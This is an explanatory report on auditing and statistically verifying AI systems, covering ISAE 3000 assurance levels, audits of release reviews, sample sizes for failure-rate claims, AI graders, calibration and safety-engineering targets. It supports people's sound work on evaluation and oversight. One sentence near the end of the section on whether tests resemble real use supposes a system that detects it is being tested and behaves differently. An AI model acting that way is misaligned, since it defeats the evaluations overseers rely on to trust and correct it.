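IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which contains the five tests for criteria, also defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the verifier reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the verifier does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the standard still requires the work to be meaningful, which means it should increase readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than trivial.

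Readers can tell which kind of assurance they have from the wording of the verifier's conclusion. Suppose the clinic publishes a statement that its sorter marked at most 1% of urgent messages as non-urgent from January to June. With reasonable assurance, the verifier states a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the clinic's statement is correct in all material respects." With limited assurance, the verifier states its conclusion in negative form: "Based on the work we did, nothing came to our attention that makes us believe the statement is materially wrong."

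The negative form is easy to misread because a verifier who looked at very little could truthfully say that nothing came to their attention. Readers therefore need to know what the verifier did. The positive form is stronger, but ISAE 3000 sets no percentage for either level of assurance. Two verifiers could both offer reasonable assurance about the clinic after testing different numbers of messages, if each judged the remaining risk acceptably low.

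Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports only the results is not giving assurance. If a verifier trying to give assurance cannot get enough evidence, and a qualified conclusion would be inadequate, the verifier must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw.

### Auditing an AI company's release reviews

Auditors can apply much of this method directly to an AI company's internal controls. Suppose a company promises that its safety committee reviews every model before release, and an auditor wants to know whether the company kept that promise last year.

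The auditor should start with the company's release records rather than the committee's own register, which lists only the releases that reached the committee. The auditor then looks for an approval dated before each release and counts a missing record as a failure unless other evidence shows that the review took place.

There may be few enough major releases for the auditor to examine all of them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, or three to four a year. Smaller updates might number 400. In the PCAOB's example of a control test, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the failure rate is probably below 5%. At a rate just under 5%, almost 20 of the 400 updates could still have gone unreviewed. A clean sample can therefore support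 a claim that failures are rare, but to show that the committee reviewed every update, the auditor needs to check all 400, perhaps with a program that matches each release to its approval.

Complete records don't show that the reviews were any good. Gomez and colleagues give examples of tests that go beyond checking for complete records. An auditor could use a cryptographic check to confirm that the released model is identical to the one the company's evaluators tested. An auditor could also look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, and for cases where the company's safety rules stopped or changed a release. If the committee approved all 400 updates without changing any of them, the updates may all have been safe, or the committee may have approved them without properly reviewing them. The auditor would need to read some of the reviews to find out.

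Also, an unreviewed model may be harmless, and the committee may approve a dangerous one. The PCAOB similarly points out that a payment made without the required approval may still be proper, so control failures usually outnumber the resulting errors.

### Where the comparison with accounts fails

Monetary unit sampling needs a recorded total, such as the wholesaler's $10 million. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its log of use. The clinic could compare the number of messages its website received with the number the sorter processed, to check that none went missing. But a sample drawn from the log would give every message the same chance of selection, whereas monetary unit sampling is more likely to select larger invoices. To get the same benefit, the clinic would need to know beforehand which messages were the most dangerous to miss, which is what the sorter is meant to determine.

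The wholesaler's auditor also works with a fixed population, because the opinion covers debts at a particular date and all of those debts are in the ledger. But the clinic's population includes messages patients have yet to send, perhaps about an illness that was rare when the verifier took the sample, so the clinic has to assume that future messages will be similar to the sampled ones.

Materiality is harder to apply to AI. Accountants can add a $100,000 error in stock to a $200,000 error in debts and compare the sum with a $400,000 limit, but there is no agreed way to add a patient who waited overnight to a leaked medical record. The clinic can set a separate limit for each harm, as auditors do for sensitive items, but then no single figure shows whether the system as a whole is acceptable. Some AI failures are also material by nature, however rarely they happen, such as a model giving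 one person useful instructions for making a weapon. Such failures may be the main reason for an AI audit, yet the PCAOB acknowledges that auditors cannot usually design procedures to find errors that are material only because of their nature.

Errors in accounts can offset each other. If the wholesaler overstates one debt by $10,000 and understates another by $10,000, the total is still right, although the auditor will want to know why both are wrong. At the clinic, however, sending an extra routine message to a nurse does not help a patient whose chest pain the system missed. The clinic therefore needs its separate criteria for misses and false alarms, and perhaps separate results for different groups of patients. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, so a sample large enough to support a conclusion about all patients may include too few who write in Spanish to support one about them.

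Many AI systems can also give different answers to the same input, unlike an invoice, which stays the same each time the auditor reads it. One test per input may therefore not show how the system usually behaves. A verifier can still sample AI outputs at random, and the arithmetic for a sample of 100 items is the same for messages as for dollars. But the verifier lacks a common unit of harm and a closed set of records, which let a financial auditor combine many small checks into one opinion.

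### How often auditors gather too little evidence

Auditors with detailed standards still often gather too little evidence. Each year PCAOB inspects a selection of audits by the largest American firms. It records a "Part I.A" deficiency when it finds that a firm gave its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates from the reports that PCAOB published in August 2026, with the two previous years for comparison:

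| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined deficiency rate for the four largest firms, the Big Four, rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 8% by 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The rate was much higher across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

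The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky. The rates found in its inspections therefore do not generalize to all audits, just as an auditor cannot project from a handful of suspicious invoices. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, also cautions that inspection findings do not assess a firm comprehensively.

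People disagree about why the Big Four's rate fell so far. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees PCAOB, had replaced all but one of PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. PCAOB had also published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but published none this time. The post calculates that the chance of random variation producing the drop was about 1 in 14,000, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%.

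The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it cannot show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors changed which audits they picked. The post describes the suspicion it raises as speculative, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

AI auditing has a bigger problem because it has no comparable system of inspections. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* applies the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" to AI auditing. When auditors keep their methods private, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and then someone has to audit the auditor. Inspections produce figures that people can debate, but they don't end this regress, as the argument about the 8% shows.

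### Whether AI needs new grades of assurance

Some auditors think the accounting framework already suits AI. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that ISAE 3000 already settles most of what the AI assurance field keeps trying to reinvent, including evidence requirements, the form of reports and how strong a conclusion can be. Brown points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the rules for these audits on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance.

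Brown acknowledges that the results were mixed. Audit firms could check whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its stated policies. They struggled to judge how its algorithms behaved because there were hardly any criteria for that, so each firm had to develop its own. Brown blames the missing criteria rather than ISAE 3000, which is plausible because ISAE 3000 leaves the choice of criteria to others. But the audits under the Digital Services Act have shown only that ISAE 3000 works for checking a platform's procedures. They have not yet shown that it works for checking how an AI system behaves.

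Brundage and colleagues propose four new grades, called AI Assurance Levels, based on how long the audit lasts, what access the auditor has and how far the auditor relies on the company's word. The accountants' terms, "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance", don't directly specify these factors. A reader who sees "reasonable assurance" learns that the verifier considered the remaining risk acceptably low, but has to look elsewhere in the report to find out whether the verifier tested the model or read the company's summary of its own tests. However, new grades could confuse readers who already know the accountants' terms, and readers may think an unfamiliar grade is more precise than it is.

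Brown has an interest in the outcome, as do many of Brundage's co-authors. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for the Commission's approach. The proposals are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because a report could state both how strong its conclusion is and what level of access the auditors had.

Brown accepts that ISAE 3000 leaves important questions about AI unanswered, including how many outputs make a sufficient sample and how to treat a system whose answers vary. A grade based on duration and access doesn't answer them either. Whichever labels verifiers use, they need to report how many tests they ran, how they chose them and how many the system failed, so that readers can judge the evidence.

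## How many tests a claim about a failure rate needs

Before testing any urgent messages, the clinic's verifier can calculate how many to test. The wholesaler's auditor used the same calculation when deciding to check about 100 dollars.

### When no test fails

A sorter that misses exactly 1% of urgent messages has a 0.99^n chance of getting n random ones right in a row. The verifier wants that chance to be no more than 5%. Solving for n gives the zero-failure rule, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

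n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

For 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 1%, n is 298.1, so the verifier tests 299 urgent messages and passes the sorter if it gets them all right. A tolerable rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 tests. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by a small tolerable rate gives nearly the same number.

Under this rule, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items can claim a failure rate below 5%, since that limit requires 59 items without a failure. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the rule to programs that learn by trial and error, where a 5% limit at 90% confidence requires 45 runs without a failure.

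None of these numbers suits every system. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates 2,995 as an example but warns against using it as a universal sample size. The number of tests needed depends on the tolerable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares that rate to a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

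The verifier must also fix the number of tests before starting. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes this requirement when applying the same rule to a detector of AI-written text. A verifier who stops when the results look good needs a different calculation.

The rule also gives the chance that a set of audits will uncover a problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question researchers at AI companies to find out whether the researchers understand work that AI may have largely done. The table gives the number of audits needed to find at least one failure.

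| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers are small because the failure rates are high. They hold only if auditors choose the work at random and one failure doesn't make another more likely. Two projects by the same overstretched team would probably break the second condition. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors look for warning signs when failures are rarer. That may find problems sooner, but the table no longer applies.

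### Finding enough urgent messages

Only 5% of the clinic's messages are urgent, so the nurses would have to read about 5,980 random messages, or six weeks' worth, to find 299 urgent ones.

If the managers also want to make the 1% claim about patients who write in Spanish, who are 10% of patients, the nurses need to read ten times as many random messages, or about 59,800. The clinic could save reading time by picking out the Spanish messages first, but it would still have to wait more than a year for enough urgent ones, because it receives only about 130 in six months. If the sorter gets all 130 right, the verifier can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 2.3% of urgent messages in Spanish.

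Separate findings for several groups need still more tests. If five language groups are each just over the limit and each is tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 23%. To reduce this to 5%, the verifier can test each group at 99% confidence, which takes 459 urgent messages per group instead of 299.

### The price of allowing no failures

A sorter that misses 0.5% of urgent messages has half the miss rate the clinic allows. Its chance of getting 299 in a row right is 0.995^299, or about 22%, so the verifier would reject it about 78% of the time.

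If the verifier allowed one miss but still ran 299 tests, a sorter at the 1% limit would pass 20% of the time instead of 5%. To keep false acceptance at 5%, the verifier has to test 473 messages. The table gives the chance of passing under three plans, each with 95% confidence.

| True miss rate | 299 tests, no misses allowed | 473 tests, up to 1 miss | About 1,940 tests, up to 12 misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
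| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 82% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Allowing one miss and testing more messages reduces both kinds of error. A sorter with a true miss rate of 0.1% fails the check 8% of the time instead of 26%, and one with a true rate of 2% is even less likely to pass. But a sorter with a true rate of 0.5% still fails about two times in three. To give it a good chance of passing, the clinic needs more than six times as many tests as the zero-failure rule requires.

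The number of tests needed depends more on how far a system's error rate is from the limit than on the number of groups. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied systems that act only when they are confident enough and otherwise leave the case to someone else. They calculated how many cases would give such a system an 80% chance of passing a 10% limit on its error rate. With a true error rate of 5%, a single group needed 179 cases, and each of fifty groups needed 450. With a true rate of 9%, each of the fifty groups needed 13,407.

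So a developer who wants to pass without an enormous test needs a system whose failure rate is well below the limit. Failing a small test that allows no failures doesn't show that a system is bad, because many good systems fail such tests too.

### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

A test with no failures is more persuasive if a good system is much more likely than a bad one to produce that result. A sorter that misses 0.5% of urgent messages is about four and a half times as likely to get all 299 urgent test messages right as one that misses 1%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now favour the lower one by about four and a half to one.

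Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this approach to judge tests in which researchers try to get harmful answers out of AI models. At the same two rates, it takes 458 tests with no harmful answers to favour the better model by ten to one. If a regulator starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, the regulator needs odds of a hundred to one, which takes 915 such tests. If both rates are ten times lower, reaching those odds takes 9,204 tests.

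Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 questions. Seven had the 299 questions needed for a 1% limit, but none had the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. AdvBench, a well-known set, has 520 harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 95%. Kaur concludes that these test sets are useful for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

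### Estimating a rate and comparing two systems

Sometimes the managers want to know the miss rate itself, not just whether it is below a limit. The usual estimate is the share of tests that failed, with a margin of error. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is that share and n is the number of tests. If the sorter misses 10 of 1,000 urgent messages, the estimate is 1%, plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

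*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses a similar formula to decide when a system passes. The observed rate must be below the limit by more than the margin. The formula is an approximation that works badly when failures are few. With no failures, it gives a rate of 0% and a margin of zero, however few tests the verifier ran. When there are few or no failures, verifiers should use an exact method, of which the zero-failure rule is the simplest case. For example, if a schedule lists 3 misses in 400 urgent messages, the sorter's observed miss rate is below 1%, but the exact method shows only that the true rate is probably below 1.9%.

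Showing that one system is better than another takes many more tests. Suppose the vendor says that version 3.2 halves the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a verifier needs 3,679 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. The clinic would take about 17 months to receive that many urgent messages.

The verifier can reduce the number of tests needed by giving both versions the same messages. Otherwise one version may do better only because its messages were easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which a typical model might score 50%. If the analysis treats two models' scores as unrelated, they must differ by about 11 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points,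 and also averaging several answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

### Tests that repeat each other

All these calculations assume that each test adds new information. But a vendor might write 30 messages and produce ten versions of each by changing the patient's age or the spelling. If the sorter gets one version right, it will probably get the others right too, so the verifier learns less from these 300 messages than from 300 written separately.

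Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ (rho) is how strongly results within a cluster agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ten versions of each message and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 300 messages provide only as much information as about 158 independent ones. If there are no failures, that supports an upper limit of roughly 2% on the failure rate, instead of the 1% that 300 independent messages would support. Kaur recommends this calculation only as a rough guide and wants reports to use a statistical model of the clusters.

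Real messages can form clusters too. One patient may write five times about the same illness, and a verifier who picks messages from a single week may get many from one flu outbreak. The clinic can reduce this clustering by spreading its sample over several months and taking only one message from each patient.

Many AI systems vary their answers to the same question, so verifiers often run each test more than once. Repeated runs show how consistent the system is, but not how it would handle other questions. If the sorter reads 100 urgent messages 30 times each, the verifier has 3,000 results but only 100 messages. If the sorter gives the same answer every time it reads a given message, a perfect record supports an upper limit of only about 3% on its failure rate.

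*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes two things a benchmark score might mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on those particular questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions, and it has a larger margin of error because the benchmark contains only some of them. A difference between two models may therefore be clear in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A verifier making a claim about patients nearly always needs generalized accuracy.

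NIST also recommends separating the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. The models it tested averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set about a table of penguins, models tended to answer each question the same way every time, but some questions were much harder than others. On the set about logical fallacies, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the answers were less consistent. Repeating each question would therefore improve the estimate more for the fallacies set than for the penguin set, which would benefit more from additional questions.

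If labelled messages are plentiful, testing a new message is more useful than running an old one again. Repeats are worthwhile when labels cost much more than runs, for example when a doctor has to decide whether each message is urgent.

The verifier must also report what was counted. Kaur gives the example of a safety report on Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Testers collected five answers to each of 328 prompts. The report gave the number of prompts that had produced a harmful answer, which was four, but not the share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful. Users would want to know that share because they receive answers one at a time.

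Official guidance leaves the number of tests to the evaluator. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the EU, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators calculate the number from the size of difference they want to detect, and run each question several times if the budget allows. This guidance builds on draft US practices in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026.

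Evaluators often adjust their instructions to a model to get its best performance. The network tells them to do this on separate questions from those used for the final result, which makes the final sample smaller. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test, though it says the right split depends on how many questions there are. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would then have only 200 to 300 left, which is barely enough for a 1% limit.

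### When the grader makes mistakes

Mistakes by the people or programs that grade the tests also change how many tests are needed. If the clinic's checkers notice only 90% of the sorter's misses, a sorter with a true rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 0.9%, and the verifier will need 332 clean tests instead of 299. If the checkers notice only half of the misses, the verifier will need 598.

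AI graders are much cheaper than nurses, but they can produce more false alarms than there are real failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 other pairs as similar. If a grader with the same error rates marked 1,000 chatbot answers, of which 10 were wrong, it would flag about 9 of the wrong answers and about 32 of the good ones. The chatbot's failure rate would appear to be about 4% instead of 1%.

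If the verifier knows how often the grader errs, the rate can be corrected. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags. In the example, the formula gives a corrected failure rate of (4.0% − 3.2%) / (87.1% − 3.2%), or about 1%. But the false-alarm rate comes from only 94 human-labelled pairs, and if the grader had wrongly flagged one more of them, the corrected failure rate would have been below zero.

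*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether AI systems recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For one collection of films, the study had only three human-labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. The paper reported the uncorrected rates as its main results.

More AI grading can't make up for too few human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) splits the uncertainty into a part that shrinks as the AI grades more answers and a part that depends only on the human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculated how many human labels are enough when AI grading is unlimited. In one of their examples, the grader approved 30% of bad answers and rejected 10% of good ones. It took about 200 human labels to estimate the share of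 good answers to within about 5 percentage points, which is far too imprecise for a 1% limit.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader can barely tell good answers from bad, because the verifier then divides by a number close to zero. A grader with high overall accuracy can still have this problem, because approving every answer is usually correct when failures are rare.

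For rare failures, it may be better to have people check every answer the grader flags. In the chatbot example, they would read about 40 answers instead of 1,000 and remove the false alarms. They would not find the failures the grader missed, so they would still need to measure its catch rate on known failures. They should also label answers before seeing the AI's verdict. In the catalogue study, the form showed labellers the verdict, and the researchers acknowledged that this could have swayed them towards agreeing with it.

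### Why confidence scores are harder to verify

The sorter scores each message by how likely it is to be urgent, and a nurse might use the scores to decide which messages to read first. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the messages rated 80% likely to be urgent are urgent. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the true one. Measuring it takes far more labelled cases than measuring a failure rate.

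Jason Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives how precisely anyone can estimate it from random labelled cases. The size of the unavoidable error is roughly:

(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

Here m is the number of labelled cases, ε is the system's error rate, and L is how quickly the gap can change as the stated probability changes. The cube root comes from having to group cases with similar scores. Narrow groups contain few cases, so chance has a large effect, while wide groups can hide a gap that is positive at one end and negative at the other. Even with the best group width, halving the estimation error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a failure rate.

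Wang also finds that no method can detect a calibration error as large as the system's error rate, ε, without roughly 1/ε labelled cases, which is enough to expect about one mistake. For a system that errs 1% of the time, that is about 100 cases. Estimating the calibration error to within a fixed fraction of the error rate takes more labels, and the number quadruples each time the error rate halves. Wang sums this up by saying that better models are harder to audit.

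Wang then applied the formula to 11 entries for well-known benchmarks, with L set to 1. In seven, the improvement developers typically claim was too small to detect. Five of the entries appear here, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest detectable difference in calibration | Typical claimed improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 2.2 | 2 to 5 |
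| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 7.9 | 5 to 15 |
| BBQ (bias), one category | 500 | 8.4 | 3 to 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | 11.2 | 5 to 15 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 13.6 | 5 to 15 |

The table's third column is about calibration, but developers usually report how many questions a model answered correctly or how many tasks it completed, which are much easier to compare. Wang puts the smallest detectable difference in accuracy on MMLU at 0.6 points. When Wang compared published accuracy scores for pairs of leading models, 77% of the 64 differences were large enough to distinguish from chance. So the table doesn't show that most claimed improvements are noise, though Wang concludes something close to that.

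The formula also describes the worst case, in which the gap changes smoothly with the score but could otherwise take any shape. A verifier needs fewer labels if they have good reason to expect a simple shape or can choose which scores to test. The proofs leave some constants unspecified, so the values in the table are approximate.

Wang estimates that checking a medical AI system under the EU's AI Act could take 1.25 million labels, but only about 707,000 labelled images are available. Wang chose the settings for illustration: ten demographic groups, the smallest making up 5% of patients; an error rate of 5%; and calibration measured to within 2 points. Each group then needs 6,250 labelled cases. Finding that many in the smallest group takes a random sample of 125,000, and Wang multiplies this by ten.

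But the multiplication counts the same sample ten times. A single random sample of 125,000 patients would contain about 6,250 from a group of that size, and at least as many from each larger group. A sample of 125,000 is well within the number of images available. If the verifier can select patients by group, 62,500 labels are enough. Checking calibration across small groups still takes many labels, but Wang's example doesn't show that it is impossible.

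The clinic's 1% claim is about how the sorter handles urgent messages, not about its confidence scores, so none of this affects it. The managers would need Wang's result only if they wanted nurses to rely on those scores.

### Whether the tests resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the verifier draws the tests from the uses that matter. The vendor's tidy test messages break this assumption. Suppose 10% of real urgent messages mention the main symptom only in the last line, and the sorter misses 20% of those. Its true miss rate is then at least 2%, twice the limit, even if it sorts every tidy message correctly.

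Public benchmarks may have the same weakness. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real questions. They could still be good tests of deliberate attacks, which may look nothing like ordinary questions. Kaur couldn't check this because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

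*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests describing the conditions in which a system will operate and how often each occurs, then drawing test cases at random from that description. This is useful when real cases are scarce or dangerous to collect and a simulator can supply the tests. But the reliability of the claim depends on how accurate the description is, so someone has to check the description against real use.

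The clinic can more easily take random messages from its own website, in every language its patients use. If the verifier wants extra examples of an unusual kind, such as messages with the symptom at the end, they can test these separately. They should then weight each kind by its real share of messages when calculating the overall miss rate. Otherwise the extra examples would make the sorter look worse than it is.

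Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of messages patients were sending at the time, and it can mislead if the system can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently.

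## How safety engineers handle failures too rare to count

The clinic can test its 1% limit because it receives 299 urgent messages in about six weeks. Aircraft makers have a much harder target, because some systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure under the zero-failure rule, or 342,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop.

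Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the target of one failure in a billion hours reasonable. Even at that rate, a critical system has about a 10% chance of failing at least once across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

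Engineers can repair each fault as they find it and use the trend to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. Between the first repair and the sixth, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

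Progress slows because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so engineers must test the repaired program further before they can trust it as much as the old one.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that software will keep working after t₀ hours without failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a billion hours without failure, it therefore has only an even chance of surviving another billion.

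### What driverless cars have shown so far

Americans have 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

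Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is close to RAND's number, but RAND's test requires miles without a death, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. In that combined category, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%.

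Serious crashes are frequent enough to count. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show a lower rate. But a lower rate of serious crashes implies a lower rate of deaths only if both have mostly the same causes. A car could avoid nearly all the crashes that injure people and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

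Independent evidence also favours Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small.

These results don't apply to every road, because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), while RAND's death rate covers the whole country. Strigini pointed out, in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), that RAND's calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. If Waymo changed its software during the 271.3 million miles, those miles are evidence about several versions, and the newest may have driven only a small share of them.

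### How strict a target should be

Engineers often set targets with IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems that defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one failure limit for systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for systems that act often or continuously. The last column applies the zero-failure rule to the highest failure rate allowed at each level for continuous systems.

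| Level | Chance of failing when needed (occasional use) | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
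| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The required level depends on how bad the harm would be, how often the danger arises and how often people are exposed to it. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises too high once every ten years, and a worker is nearby 10% of the time. Without a shutdown system, an explosion would kill someone about once in 100 years. If the company tolerates one such death in 50,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 500 times it is needed, which is SIL 2. If a worker were always nearby, the limit would be 1 in 5,000, or SIL 3. An explosion that could kill ten people might also call for SIL 3, because the company would tolerate it less often.

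A verifier can test the SIL 2 shutdown system by simulating about 1,500 pressure rises. At higher levels, testing becomes much less practical. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but it also notes that such high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains.

Engineers therefore rely partly on stricter development practices at higher levels. But following the practices for SIL 4 doesn't show that a system fails as rarely as SIL 4 requires. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still disagreed about what following these practices proves. Meanwhile, targets had become stricter. The protection system of a planned British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion times it was needed, compared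 with once in 10 million for the one at Sizewell B, an earlier British reactor.

### Adding prior belief

A verifier usually has some opinion before testing begins. The clinic's verifier might have seen the same sorter work well elsewhere and be 80% sure that it misses at most 0.1% of urgent messages. Bayesian statistics can combine this belief with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible miss rate, and few people could honestly provide them all.

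Conservative Bayesian inference needs only the partial belief and assumes the worst about everything else. In this example, it treats the 80% as a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, the highest rate that fits the belief. It puts the other 20% just above the clinic's 1% limit, where a bad sorter is most likely to pass the tests. After n tests without a miss, the probability that the sorter meets the limit is at least:

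0.8 × 0.999^n / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n)

After 100 clean tests, this probability is 91%. It reaches 95% after 173 clean tests, compared with the 299 that the zero-failure rule requires. The two 95% figures mean different things. The one reached after 173 tests is a probability about this particular sorter, and it depends on the verifier's starting belief of 80%, so it will be too high if that belief was too optimistic.

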